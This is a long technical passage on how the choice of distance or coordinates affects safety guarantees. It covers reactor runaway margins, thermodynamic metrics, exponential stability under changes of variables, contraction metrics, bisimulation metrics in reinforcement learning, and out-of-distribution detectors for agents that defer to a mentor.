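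The rule would have kept T2 far from danger, but a 100 °C margin gives less protection when the onset temperature is higher. With E/R at 10,000 K, staying 100 K below the onset slows the reaction about 4,200-fold if the onset is at 400 K, but only 11-fold if it is at 700 K.

The onset is not a fixed property of the mixture either, because it depends on the sensitivity of the test equipment. CSB's *Givaudan Second Investigation Update* (2025), on a later explosion, describes a test in which the equipment warms a sample in steps and checks at each step whether the sample is heating itself. The onset is the temperature of the first step at which the equipment detects self-heating. For the example reaction, an instrument ten times more sensitive would lower a 400 K onset by 34 K.

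### Unreacted material

Cooling a reactor can make it less safe, because the reaction slows and unreacted material can build up and later react all at once. AIChE's *Excess Cooling Can Cause a Runaway Reaction* describes an accident at a British dye factory in 1996. Operators overheated a batch, stopped the feed, cooled the batch below its required range, and then resumed feeding. They could not control the temperature after that, and the reactor exploded.

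Ball and Gray (2012), in *Thermal instability and runaway criteria*, find another danger of cold in continuous-flow tanks, where colder coolant can set off large temperature swings. Semenov's balance can't show these swings because it ignores how reactants are used up. Ball and Gray therefore want engineers to check whether a small disturbance grows or dies away, which requires equations for both temperature and concentration.

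One way to convert concentration into temperature is to use the heat the reaction would release. The adiabatic temperature is the temperature the contents would reach if all the remaining material reacted without any cooling. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) limits both the adiabatic and the actual temperature of a polymer reactor. The conversion gives the exact final temperature but ignores how fast the material reacts. A mixture at 350 K that can still warm by 50 K has the same adiabatic temperature as one at 300 K that can still warm by 100 K. If the reaction rate is proportional to concentration and E/R is 10,000 K, the first mixture releases heat about 58 times as fast.

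### How recent learning controllers weigh temperature and concentration

*Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)* (2025) tests learning on a simulated reactor with the same chemistry as T2's. The controller must keep the reactor below 480 K, which is 5 K above the steady state. Its cost function gives every state variable the same weight, so it penalizes a deviation of 1 mol/L as much as a deviation of 1 K. But according to the reactor's data, 1 mol/L of the main ingredient releases enough heat to warm the contents by 2.9 K, and 1 mol/L of the solvent in the dangerous reaction releases enough to warm them by 20.6 K.

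The natural unit of temperature also differs between the two reactions. At 480 K, it is 15 K for the intended reaction and 2.4 K for the dangerous one. Over the last 5 K before the limit, the intended reaction speeds up 1.4-fold and the dangerous one 8.2-fold. A distance that suits the intended reaction therefore gives too little warning of the dangerous one.

The controller starts from the best control law for a linear model of the steady state. In that model, the effect of solvent concentration on temperature is zero to four decimal places, because the dangerous reaction is still slow at 475 K. Even so, the controller never exceeded the limit in 50 training episodes. A standard learning algorithm that started from random settings exceeded it once in one trial and nine times in another. This suggests that a good starting point helps, but it doesn't test the weights, which appear in the cost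 function rather than in a bound on risk.

In *HOFLON*, Durkin and colleagues treat staying close to past operating data as a proxy for safety. Their program learns the region that past start-ups covered, and a penalty discourages actions that lead away from it. On average, the program outperformed the best start-up in the records. But the penalty is soft, and the scaling affects how far from the data a temperature deviation appears to be.

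*Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) uses separate tolerances instead, and rewards a controller for staying within 2.0 units of the target concentration and 1.0 unit of the target temperature. It also sets a fixed penalty for runaway. (The paper describes runaway as a temperature below −50 °C, which is probably a slip.)

*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) avoids the problem by assuming a constant temperature. All four state variables are concentrations in mol/L, and the estimated Lipschitz constant of 1.11 for the dynamics would be the same in any other unit of concentration. *A Robust Model Predictive Control Method for Networked Control Systems* (2025) includes both temperature and concentration, but for this reactor it drops the safety margins its guarantee depends on.

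Many learning methods don't promise to respect a temperature limit every time. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) explains that the standard framework limits only the expected cost of violations over many runs. In *Heteroscedastic Gaussian Process Q-learning for Sample Efficient Experimentation* (2026), a penalty enforces a limit of 420 K on a simulated reactor. The most rewarding policy runs close to that limit with the penalty and at about 560 K without it. Random variation is small while the batch is cold and large near the limit, because the same Arrhenius law amplifies disturbances. A learner that assumed constant noise would be overconfident near the limit, where the policy keeps the reactor.

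### Distances from thermodynamics

Thermodynamics has distances between states that need no weights chosen by an engineer. Frank Weinhold built one from the second derivatives of a system's internal energy, and George Ruppeiner built one from those of its entropy. *Homogeneity and thermodynamic identities in geometrothermodynamics* (2017) notes that Ruppeiner's metric is Weinhold's divided by the temperature.

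For a body with fixed volume and a constant heat capacity C, the distance between temperatures T₁ and T₂ is 2√C · (√T₂ − √T₁) in Weinhold's metric and √C · ln(T₂/T₁) in Ruppeiner's. The table compares the step from 300 to 310 K with the step from 600 to 610 K.

| Distance | First step divided by second |
|---|---|
| Temperature | 1.00 |
| Weinhold | 1.41 |
| Ruppeiner | 1.98 |
| Logarithm of the reaction rate | 3.94 |

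A system's energy fluctuates slightly even in equilibrium, and *Measuring thermodynamic length* (Crooks, 2007) explains that thermodynamic length measures a path by how many of these natural fluctuations it spans. For a body of fixed volume, this length is Ruppeiner's distance divided by the square root of Boltzmann's constant. The temperature of a litre of water fluctuates by about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ K at 300 K, so warming it to 310 K spans about 570 billion fluctuations.

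The length also sets a lower bound on dissipation. If someone moves a system along a path in N small steps, lets it settle after each one and then returns the same way, the total dissipation is at least about the squared length divided by N. Sivak and Crooks (2012), in *Thermodynamic metrics and optimal paths*, extend this to continuous changes by including the system's settling time in the length. The wasted work is then at least the squared length divided by the duration of the change. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) describes the same metric as a kind of friction that resists changes to the controls.

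Hernando Quevedo objects in *Geometrothermodynamics* that Weinhold's metric depends on how one describes the system. Physicists can describe the same gas by its internal energy or by another thermodynamic potential, such as its free energy. Switching between them by a Legendre transformation can change the metric, even though the physical predictions stay the same. For small changes in temperature, entropy, pressure and volume, the metric built from the internal energy gives a squared length of dT · dS − dp · dV. Using the free energy instead gives −dT · dS − dp · dV. When a gas warms at fixed volume, the second expression is negative, so it can't be the square of a distance.

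Quevedo's remedy allows only metrics that keep their form under Legendre transformations, but *Geometrothermodynamics of black holes* (2007) acknowledges a "vast number" of these, so the choice remains open. Feng and Crooks (2008), in *Far-from-Equilibrium Measurements of Thermodynamic Length*, instead define length by Fisher information, which measures how easily one can tell two probability distributions apart. Their definition uses the probabilities of the system's microscopic states, so it doesn't require choosing a potential. Crooks adds that the older definitions are essentially equivalent for large systems. In the table, however, the remaining factor of temperature changes the relative size of the two steps.

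### Whether thermodynamic distances detect runaway

None of these equilibrium distances is especially large between a safe reactor and one near runaway. The formulas for warming a body include its heat capacity but not activation energy, so they give the same distances for water and an explosive mixture with the same heat capacity.

They also don't include the cooling. Two vessels like the one in Semenov's model could have walls at 299 and 301 K. The contents of the first settle at 304.7 K, and those of the second pass through 304.7 K on their way to an explosion. At that moment the contents of both vessels are in the same thermodynamic state, so the distance between them is zero.

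The derivation of Sivak and Crooks's metric starts from equilibrium and doesn't cover a running reactor, which is in a steady state with heat constantly flowing through it. The metric might otherwise be more promising, because it grows when a system takes longer to settle. A reactor settles more slowly as it approaches the critical point, since the heat made and the heat lost then respond almost equally to a change in temperature.

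Crooks points out that the statistical distance behind thermodynamic length also applies out of equilibrium. An engineer could use it to compare the temperature fluctuations of whole running reactors, including their cooling. Near the critical point, small disturbances cause larger and longer temperature swings, so this distance could show that a reactor is approaching runaway. To calculate it, the engineer would need either the reaction's activation energy and the strength of the cooling, or long records from a reactor running close to runaway.

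## Changing coordinates until a system looks strongly stable

A reactor close to runaway takes longer to settle after a disturbance, so engineers want to know whether a system returns to rest and how fast. They usually look for exponential stability, which means that a system starting at distance D from its rest point is at most c · e^(−λt) · D away after time t, where c and the rate λ are fixed positive numbers. A change of coordinates can give a system this property or take it away.

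### A system that settles slowly

Suppose a quantity x returns to zero according to

dx/dt = −x³,

with time in seconds and x in units that make the coefficient 1. If x starts at x₀, it equals x₀/√(1 + 2x₀²t) after t seconds. From x = 1 it takes 49.5 seconds to reach 0.1 and about 5,000 seconds to reach 0.01. Each further tenfold reduction takes a hundred times as long as the one before. Under an exponential bound, equal reductions would take equal times, so no c and λ fit, and the system is stable but not exponentially stable.

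Now describe the same states by

y = sign(x) · e^(−1/(2x²)),

with y = 0 at x = 0. The slope of y is y/x³. Multiplying it by dx/dt = −x³ gives dy/dt = −y, so y shrinks exponentially with c = 1 and λ = 1. Any other rate is available too. With −100/(2x²) as the exponent, for example, λ is 100 per second.

The system itself moves no faster than before, as the table shows.

| x | y | Time since x = 1 | Change in x per unit of y |
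|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.607 | 0 s | 1.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.135 | 1.5 s | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 0.0000037 | 12 s | 2,150 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | 49.5 s | 5.2 × 10¹⁸ |

The system takes 49.5 seconds to get from the first state to the last in either coordinate. The new coordinate places the states near rest so close together that the slow final approach looks like a long exponential decay.

### What the new coordinate costs

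The last column grows without limit as y approaches zero, so the map from y back to x is not Lipschitz at the rest point. If y is within 10⁻⁶ of zero, x may still be as large as 0.19. Tightening the bound on y to 10⁻¹² lowers the bound on x only to 0.13, and tightening it to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ lowers it only to 0.047. A program that stores y as a 64-bit floating-point number rounds y to zero for every x below about 0.026.

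Disturbances are just as easy to misjudge. When a system obeys dy/dt = −y, a steady push of 0.001 per second displaces y by only 0.001, but y = 0.001 corresponds to x = 0.27. If the push instead acts on x, the system comes to rest where x³ = 0.001, at x = 0.1, which is a hundred times as far as the same push would move a system with dx/dt = −x.

The change of coordinates shrinks the certified radius too. If risk rises by 0.1 per unit of x, its Lipschitz constant in y is infinite, as it was for the car's kinetic energy near standstill. Using kinetic energy in place of speed also changes the decay rate. If drag slows a boat in proportion to its speed, so that the speed decays at a rate of 1 per minute, the kinetic energy decays at 2 per minute.

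### The general theorem

The cubic example is typical. Grüne, Sontag and Wirth (1999), in *Asymptotic stability equals exponential stability, and ISS equals finite energy gain*, proved that suitable coordinates make almost any stable system exponentially stable. Their theorem covers systems dx/dt = f(x, d) with n state variables and a disturbance d, under these conditions:

- The disturbances come from a closed and bounded set, and none of them moves the rest point.
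- f is continuous, and away from the rest point it is locally Lipschitz in x, with constants that hold for every disturbance.
- The system settles from every starting state, within a bound that depends only on the starting distance and the time.
- n is neither 4 nor 5.

There is then a change of variables after which the distance from rest at time t is at most e^(−t) times the starting distance, whatever the disturbance does. (The new coordinates have to cover the whole space. The y above only runs from −1 to 1, but x · e^(−1/(2x²)) covers the whole line and shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t).)

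The proof starts from a Lyapunov function, a quantity that decreases along every trajectory, like the height of a ball rolling into a bowl. Grüne and colleagues relabel its values so that they decrease exponentially, then reshape each surface of constant value into a sphere around the rest point. The resulting change of variables is smooth away from the rest point and has a continuous derivative there, but its inverse need only be continuous at that point. For the cubic system, the inverse cannot be smooth there, because a change that is smooth in both directions would preserve the slope of the dynamics at the rest point, which is 0 for −x³ and −1 for −y.

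The excluded dimensions come from the reshaping step, which needs surfaces that are smoothly equivalent to spheres. Kvalheim and Sontag (2025), in *Global linearization of asymptotically stable systems without hyperbolicity*, settled the case n = 4 for systems without disturbances, using Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture. They also showed that, in every dimension, such a system has continuous coordinates in which it obeys dy/dt = −y near its rest point. If the system is smooth, the coordinates can also be smooth away from the rest point, except perhaps when n = 5. That case is equivalent to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which OpenAI disproved in December 2026, so some smooth systems with five state variables have no such smooth coordinates. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, describes two proofs, one of them already written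 in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

Grüne and colleagues prove a similar result for disturbances that do move the system away from rest. They change the coordinates of the disturbance as well as the state, and get a standard bound on the state's total squared size with a coefficient of exactly 1. In the cubic system, recording each push as its cube root turns the push of 0.001 into 0.1, the same number as the displacement.

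They see no "practical" consequences, since finding the coordinates is no easier than proving stability. But the theorem does limit what a reader can infer from a published rate. An exponential rate of 1 per second is compatible with almost any speed of settling unless the coordinates are also given.

### Contraction metrics

Contraction theory, which Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine introduced in 1998, compares trajectories with each other instead of with a rest point. A contraction metric is a distance under which neighbouring trajectories always approach each other at a rate of at least λ. Its weights may differ from state to state. Unlike the travel times for the car, this distance doesn't measure the effort of getting from one state to another.

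For a small difference δ between two states, the metric gives a squared length of δᵀMδ, where M is a symmetric matrix that may depend on the state. Let A be the matrix of slopes of the dynamics. The metric must satisfy

dM/dt + AᵀM + MA + 2λM ≤ 0,

which means that multiplying the left side by δᵀ and δ never gives a positive number. The first three terms describe how fast the squared length changes as the system moves. The inequality requires the squared length to fall at a rate of at least 2λ, so the length itself falls at a rate of at least λ.

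*Analytical SLAM Without Linearization* (2015) mentions two simple sources for M: rescaling the states, or physics, for instance a machine's inertia.

An oven shows what rescaling can do. Suppose two runs of the same oven differ by x₁ kelvins in temperature and x₂ kilowatts in heater power. Each difference decays at a rate of 1 per minute, but a difference of one kilowatt also drives the temperatures apart by 10 K per minute:

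dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 10x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₂.

If the runs start at the same temperature and 1 kW apart, their temperatures are 3.7 K apart after a minute and then converge. The Euclidean distance in kelvins and kilowatts rises from 1 to 3.7 before it falls, so it is not a contraction metric. If one kilowatt counts as w kelvins instead, the matrix inequality reduces to λ ≤ 1 − 5/w, so any w above 5 gives a contraction metric.

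A contraction metric also gives a bound on how far disturbances can push two runs apart. If a disturbance adds at most D to the distance per minute, runs that start together never get farther apart than D/λ. The table applies this bound to a draught that changes the temperature by up to 2 K per minute and to a fault that changes the heater power by up to 0.1 kW per minute.

| One kilowatt counts as | Guaranteed λ per minute | Temperature bound, draught | Temperature bound, heater fault |
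|---|---|---|---|
| 1 K | none | none | none |
| 10 K | 0.5 | 4.0 K | 2.0 K |
| 20 K | 0.75 | 2.7 K | 2.7 K |
| 1,000 K | 0.995 | 2.0 K | 101 K |
| True worst case | – | 2.0 K | 1.0 K |

A program that uses plain Euclidean distance gets the first row if it records power in kilowatts and the fourth row if it records power in watts. The first row shows no contraction, while the fourth has the highest rate in the table but a bound for the heater fault that is about a hundred times too large. All the bounds are true, and the best weight depends on which disturbance the engineer expects.

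Certificates in different metrics can't be combined. *Asymptotic stability equals exponential stability* (Jongeneel, 2024) pairs the oven's equations with a mirror image in which the 10 multiplies x₁ in the second equation. Each system contracts under its own weights. But their average has a 5 in both equations, and if x₁ = x₂, both differences grow at a rate of 4. A controller that blends two certified controllers can therefore be unstable. If both systems contract in the same metric, their average does too, because the inequality is linear in the dynamics.

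### The model and the region

*Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (Preciado, 2026) uses a nonlinear test system, dx₁/dt = −x₁ and dx₂/dt = −x₂ + x₁². In Euclidean distance, neighbouring states can separate wherever x₁ is above 1 or below −1. If x₂ is replaced with x₂ + x₁², both coordinates decay at a rate of 1 everywhere. Fixed weights are enough if x₁ stays between −2 and 2, since multiplying x₁ by 10 before measuring distance gives a contraction rate of λ = 0.8. No fixed weights work over the whole plane, because the x₁² term becomes steeper without limit.

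A metric certified for a model may fail for the real machine. In the oven, a weight of 10 K per kilowatt gives λ = 0.5, but if a kilowatt really drives the temperatures apart by 25 K per minute, the distance can grow. Preciado calculates how much error a certificate can absorb. Suppose the left side of the matrix inequality is at most −η, which leaves some room. If the model's rates of change are wrong by at most δ₀ and their slopes by at most δ₁, the real system still contracts at rate λ or faster as long as

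η > μ₁ · δ₀ + 2b · δ₁.

Here b is an upper bound on M, and μ₁ measures how quickly M changes from state to state. When M is constant, μ₁ is zero and only errors in the model's slopes matter. These are the harder errors to bound, because a model can fit every measurement closely and still have the wrong slopes between measurements.

The inequality must also hold wherever the system goes. For two trajectories some distance apart, a whole path connecting their starting points must stay in the certified region as the dynamics carry it along, not just the two trajectories. In chaotic systems, small differences keep growing, so no choice of coordinates or weights gives a contraction metric with fixed upper and lower bounds.

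### A learned metric for a quadrotor

In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) trained a controller and a contraction metric together for a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables. Their program bounds the matrix inequality over a whole region instead of testing sample points. The certified region is 20 m wide in each direction and allows speeds of up to 5 m/s along each axis and up to 22.5° of roll and pitch. Training took 644 seconds.

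The guarantee is that the distance between the actual and the planned flight, measured in the learned metric, is at most e^(−0.1t) times its starting value, with t in seconds. This bound takes about 23 seconds to shrink tenfold. The bound on Euclidean distance is √50 (about 7.1) times weaker, because the metric may weight squared length up to 50 times as heavily in some directions as in others. That bound takes about 20 seconds to fall below the starting error.

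The guarantee also requires a tube around the planned flight to lie inside the certified region. Harapanahalli and colleagues give a simple sufficient test. If every state within a Euclidean distance R of the plan is in the region, the guarantee covers starting errors of up to R/√50. This distance counts one radian as much as one metre, so for a quadrotor meant to hover level in the middle of the region, the limit of 22.5° (0.39 radians) means R can be at most 0.39. The test then covers a position error of only about 5.6 cm, although the edge of the region is 10 m away. A tube measured in the learned metric could cover more, but it is hard to compute.

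In simulations, flights from random starting points throughout the region converged to the plan, including some that temporarily left the region. The controller evidently works far beyond what the simple test can certify, but these flights are evidence about the simulated model and don't extend the proof.

### What survives a change of coordinates

Some safety properties are the same in all coordinates, while others are preserved only by coordinate changes that are bi-Lipschitz over the states in question. The next table compares a bi-Lipschitz change, such as a change of units, with a change like the one in the cubic example, which is continuous in both directions but not bi-Lipschitz at the rest point.

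| Property | Bi-Lipschitz change | Change like the cubic example's |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the system settles at its rest point | same | same |
| Which physical states are safe, and whether the system stays among them | same | same |
| Time needed to reach a given set of physical states | same | same |
| Long-run exponential rate of settling | same | can appear, vanish or take any value |
| Whether the risk has a finite Lipschitz constant | same | can change |
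| Rate at which Euclidean distances shrink from the start | can change | can change |
| Size of L, margins and certified radii | can change | can change |

Even with the safe set fixed, the choice of safety value can change what a controller allows. Many controllers let a margin h shrink by at most γ · h per second, so that it never reaches zero. If the car's stopping margin is 10 m and γ is 1 per second, the margin can shrink at up to 10 m/s. Replacing h with h³ as the safety value keeps the same safe set, because h³ is positive exactly when h is. But with the same γ, the margin can shrink at only up to 3.3 m/s, because h³ changes three times as fast as h in relative terms.

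An operator can avoid this ambiguity by setting requirements in terms of physical states and times. If the cubic system must get from x = 1 to x = 0.1 within a minute, it passes with 10.5 seconds to spare, whether the engineer calculates in x or in y.

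## Distances learned or computed from outcomes

The coordinate y made a slow system look fast without changing anything physical. Similarly, any risk function, even one with a sudden jump, changes slowly under some distance. This seems to support the reply by Plaut and colleagues that a state can be any suitable encoding of the agent's situation, not just its physical position. But constructing such a distance requires knowing a good deal about the risk.

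### A distance that makes any risk change slowly

Let f be any risk function and d any metric, and define

D(x, y) = d(x, y) + |f(x) − f(y)|.

D is a metric. It is zero only for identical states because d is, it is symmetric, and it obeys the triangle inequality because both of its terms do. Since |f(x) − f(y)| is one of those terms, it can never exceed D(x, y), so f has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 with respect to D.

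This holds even if f jumps. Two states on either side of a cliff's edge are at least as far apart in D as their risks differ, however few millimetres lie between them. (D is then not a bi-Lipschitz change of d, which is how it gets around the rule that a jump keeps an infinite constant.)

The formula also has a unit problem, because it adds a length to a probability. Dividing d by a length ℓ fixes this. The constant is at most 1 for every ℓ, but the number of cells an agent needs to cover the state space still depends on ℓ.

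Suppose a valve stem can travel 10 mm. The risk is 0 up to some position, rises linearly to 1 over the next 0.1 mm, and stays there, so L is 10 per mm. An operator who wants the risk to vary by at most 0.01 within each cell needs 10,000 cells, each 0.001 mm wide.

| Distance | L used | Length of the whole scale | Cells needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| millimetres | 10 per mm | 10 mm | 10,000 |
| D with ℓ = 1 mm | 1 | 11 | 1,100 |
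| D with ℓ = 10 mm | 1 | 2 | 200 |
| D with ℓ = 1 m | 1 | 1.01 | 101 |
| difference in risk alone | 1 | 1 | 100 |

(The last row is a pseudometric, which means that different states can be at distance zero.)

Of the 10,000 cells in millimetres, 9,900 lie where the risk doesn't change. An engineer who knows where the step is can merge them into their neighbours, and the entire saving comes from knowing this. If the risk rises only once, someone who can tell whether a given position is above or below the step can locate it to within 0.1 mm with only seven answers, by halving the range each time. An agent that has to find the step by trying positions would probably cause a catastrophe within the first few tries.

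Guessing the step's location wrongly is worse than not guessing. Suppose the engineer builds D with ℓ = 10 mm and puts the step at 3 mm, but it starts at 4 mm. Under D, 4.0 and 4.1 mm are 0.01 apart. An agent that assumes L = 1 and tolerates a 0.01 rise in risk will go from 4.0 to 4.1 mm, where the risk is 1.

### Distances built from rewards and next states

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, have worked out distances that don't need the risk function as an input. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup introduced bisimulation metrics in 2004. Under these, two states are close if the same actions earn similar rewards in both and lead to similar states. Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro (2021), in *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning*, give the definition as

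d(x, y) = maxₐ ( |R(x, a) − R(y, a)| + γ · W(x, y, a) ).

R(x, a) is the reward for action a in state x, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. W is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one of the two distributions over next states into the other. This distance is measured by d itself, so the definition is circular, but harmlessly so. A program starts with all distances at zero and applies the formula repeatedly until they settle.

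For safety, let the reward be −1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. Suppose two patches of ground look the same to a rover, but from one it will fall into a pit k steps later whatever it does, and from the other it will never fall. The formula puts the patches γᵏ apart. If γ is 0.9, the distance is 0.9 for a fall one step ahead and 0.35 for a fall ten steps ahead.

The formula contains no coordinates, so recording positions in millimetres, or speed as kinetic energy, changes none of these distances, and nobody has to decide how many kelvins are equivalent to a metre. However, someone has to choose γ, which determines how much a distant fall counts. With a tolerance of 0.01, the agent treats the two patches as the same if the fall is at least 44 steps away when γ is 0.9, or at least 459 steps away when γ is 0.99. A distant fall is just as final as a near one, so choosing γ needs as much care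 as choosing units.

Newer versions follow one fixed policy instead of taking the maximum over actions. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) gives the reward term a weight c_R and the next-state term a weight c_T. Doubling c_R doubles every distance, like a change of unit, while c_T plays the role of γ and changes the distances relative to each other. In *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that users have to fix these weights beforehand, although the importance of rewards relative to next states varies between tasks and during training, so they let the weighting adapt. These distances no longer involve physical units, but they still require a way to weigh rewards against next states.

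### What each distance keeps continuous

Le Lan and colleagues worked out which functions have a finite Lipschitz constant under each distance. The value of an action is the total discounted reward an agent can expect after taking it. The value of a state is the value of its best action. In the table, N is the number of states.

| Distance between two states | What has a finite constant | Computing time grows like |
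|---|---|---|
| 1 for any two different states | every bounded function | N |
| 0 for all states | constants only | no growth |
| bisimulation | action values under the best policy | N⁵ log N |
| lax bisimulation, which may match different actions | state values under the best policy | N⁵ log N |
| largest difference in action values, best policy | action values under the best policy | N² |
| largest difference in action values, any policy | action values under every policy | unknown, possibly NP-hard |

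Published distances built from differences in action values are an example of the construction above. They give those values a constant of 1 by definition. The bisimulation metric also gives a constant of 1, so if the mentor always picks the safest action, copying an answer over a bisimulation distance d adds at most 2d to the discounted risk. The argument is the same as for the 2L bound on local generalization.

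Lax bisimulation would be dangerous for an agent that copies actions from one state to another. A mountain road with the drop on the left and its mirror image with the drop on the right have a lax distance of zero, because steering right on one matches steering left on the other. Both have the same best value, but copying "steer right" from the first road to the second sends the car over the edge.

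Le Lan and colleagues also tested the distances on 100 random decision problems, each with 200 states and five actions. They hid the values of some states and estimated each one from the nearest state whose value was known. Lax bisimulation did best for state values but failed to generalise action values. For action values, the distance built from those same values did best. The original bisimulation metric was too conservative, because it separates two states whenever any sequence of actions can distinguish them. All the distances were computed from a complete model of each problem, so the tests don't show whether an agent could learn them safely.

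### A weaker smoothness assumption

Alternatively, engineers can keep the physical distance and use Gottesman and colleagues' constant L_α, which ignores pairs of states less than α apart. Samples spaced about α apart are enough to get an upper bound on L_α, whereas data can't provide one for L.

However, the bound needs an extra margin of 2α · L_α for pairs closer than α. For the valve with α at 1 mm, L_α is 1 per mm, so the margin is 2. Risk only ranges from 0 to 1, so the bound rules nothing out. Beyond 1 mm there is no extra margin, but L_α times the distance is more than 1, so the bound still rules nothing out. The same happens for every α wider than the step. A smaller α brings L_α back to 10 per mm, which doesn't improve the bound.

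The method works better for ordinary rewards because the jumps in value between neighbouring states are small. Gottesman and colleagues assume that an agent can get from any state to any nearby one within a few steps. If one step is always enough and γ is 0.99, neighbouring states can differ in value by at most 1 percent of the full range, since an agent in the worse state can move to the better one. A catastrophe breaks this assumption because the agent can't return to safety, even when it is as close as a car centimetres past the edge of a cliff.

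### Catastrophes missing from the data

Computing a bisimulation metric requires the rewards and next states for every state, including those the agent is supposed to avoid. Suppose the only nonzero reward is the penalty for a catastrophe, and no catastrophe has happened yet. Every recorded reward is then 0, so the computed distance between any two states is also 0. An agent using that distance would treat every state as familiar and never ask for help.

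Adding rewards for a task makes the problem harder to notice but doesn't solve it. A delivery robot may have recorded the same reward in the middle of a corridor and beside an open stairwell, because it has never driven into the stairwell.

*Understanding and Addressing the Pitfalls of Bisimulation-based Representations in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a related problem in agents that learn from a fixed dataset. It attributes the poor results of bisimulation in this setting to missing transitions and unsuitable reward scales. The problem is worse because these agents learn the distance before the policy, so later experience can't correct the distance. The paper studies performance, not safety, but for safety the most serious missing transitions are failures, such as falls, that are absent from the data.

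A learned distance can reflect dangers the agent has never experienced. Engineers can crash simulated cars as often as they like, or use records of other people's accidents. A mentor can also say which states are dangerous without anyone entering them. The resulting distance can only reflect dangers that the simulator, the records or the mentor covers.

### How well learned distances work

Computing bisimulation distances exactly is impractical for camera images or long lists of sensor readings. Researchers instead train an encoder, a neural network that turns each observation into a list of numbers, so that distances between the lists match those given by the bisimulation formula. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that in DBC, a well-known version of this method, the distances can grow without limit or shrink to zero.

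Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, compared five such methods with two that don't learn a distance, SAC and DeepMDP. The tests covered 34 simulated control tasks in 370 configurations, many with distracting noise. On six of the tasks they also tried layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers in each code to a standard average and spread. The table shows the mean score over those six tasks, out of 1,000.

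| Method | Learns a distance | Without layer normalisation | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | no | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | no | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | yes | 226 | 312 |
| DBC-normed | yes | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | yes | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | yes | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | yes | 776 | 772 |

SimSR, the only distance learner that did well on these tasks, already scales its codes to length 1. DeepMDP, which learns to predict rewards and its own next code, performed about as well as SimSR once it had normalisation too. When Luo and colleagues trained encoders on the distance alone, the codes filtered out some noise, but less than codes trained only to predict the next code. They call the separate benefit of learning a distance marginal.

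One of their tests was in effect a change of coordinates. They added noise to the list of state values, then multiplied the whole list by a random matrix, which mixed the useful numbers with the noise. This change is invertible, so it loses no information and would leave an exact bisimulation metric the same. But every method got much worse as the noise grew, while unmixed noise caused only moderate losses. So learned distances depend on the choice of coordinates, unlike the exact metric. The scores also measure only how well an agent did its task, and a distance that works well enough for a task like running can still miss a hazard.

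### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Plaut and colleagues suggested taking distances from a detector of unfamiliar inputs. Many detectors work on features, the numbers a neural network computes just before it classifies an input. They commonly score an input by the Mahalanobis distance from its features to the centre of the nearest class. This is a weighted norm whose weights come from how much the features vary in the training data, much like dividing a wing's plunge and pitch by typical magnitudes. Converting a feature to another unit before fitting changes its measured spread by the same factor, so the distance stays the same.

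Some images produce features with larger numbers than others, and this affects the distance. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that images whose features are small overall get small distances whether or not they are familiar. Artificially shrinking the features of unfamiliar images made the detector miss more of them, and enlarging the features made it catch more. Plain black or single-colour images often passed as familiar because they produce weak activity in the network.

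Müller and Hein's remedy is to scale every feature vector to length 1 before fitting and scoring. This removes the score's dependence on length (*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, 2025). They tested it on 44 image classifiers and five sets of unfamiliar images, with thresholds that accept 95 percent of familiar images. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images that the detectors wrongly accepted.

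| Score | Average of 44 models | One model with uneven feature lengths | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 52.7 | 43.4 | 27.0 |
| Nearest neighbour, length 1 | 48.9 | 40.0 | 25.8 |
| Mahalanobis, raw features | 42.5 | 41.6 | 19.7 |
| Mahalanobis, length 1 | 34.9 | 26.7 | 17.7 |

On 17 sets of artificial noise images, the raw score failed 5, 10 and 14 times for three of the models, while the normalised score never failed. The normalised score did slightly worse than the raw score for three of the 44 models.

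Scaling can also change which neighbour is nearest. Suppose an agent has stored the feature vectors (10, 0) and (1, 1) and receives a new one, (2, 0). With raw features, the new vector is nearer to (1, 1), at a distance of 1.4, than to (10, 0), at a distance of 8. After all three are scaled to length 1, the new vector coincides with the first and is 0.77 from the second. An agent that copies its nearest neighbour's answer would act differently in the two cases. If a vector's length carries meaning, such as how strongly a warning sign shows up, scaling discards that information.

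These error rates are far from what the guarantee for the agent with a mentor requires. Imagine a million rounds, a thousand of them unfamiliar. The best detector in the table would let the agent act alone in about 177 of the unfamiliar ones, and it would still ask for help in about 50,000 familiar ones. Both numbers grow in proportion to the length of the run, but the theorem needs the share of questions and the total regret to approach zero. Loosening the threshold to save questions would let more unfamiliar cases through. (The tests used photographs of unfamiliar things, and most unfamiliar things are harmless, so the figures say little about how many of the misses would matter.)

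### Rarity depends on the coordinates

Some detectors estimate the density of the training data and flag inputs where it is low. Changing units or weights, such as converting metres to millimetres, multiplies every density by the same factor, so the ranking of inputs by density stays the same. A perfect density model would therefore not require choosing how many kelvins are equivalent to one metre.

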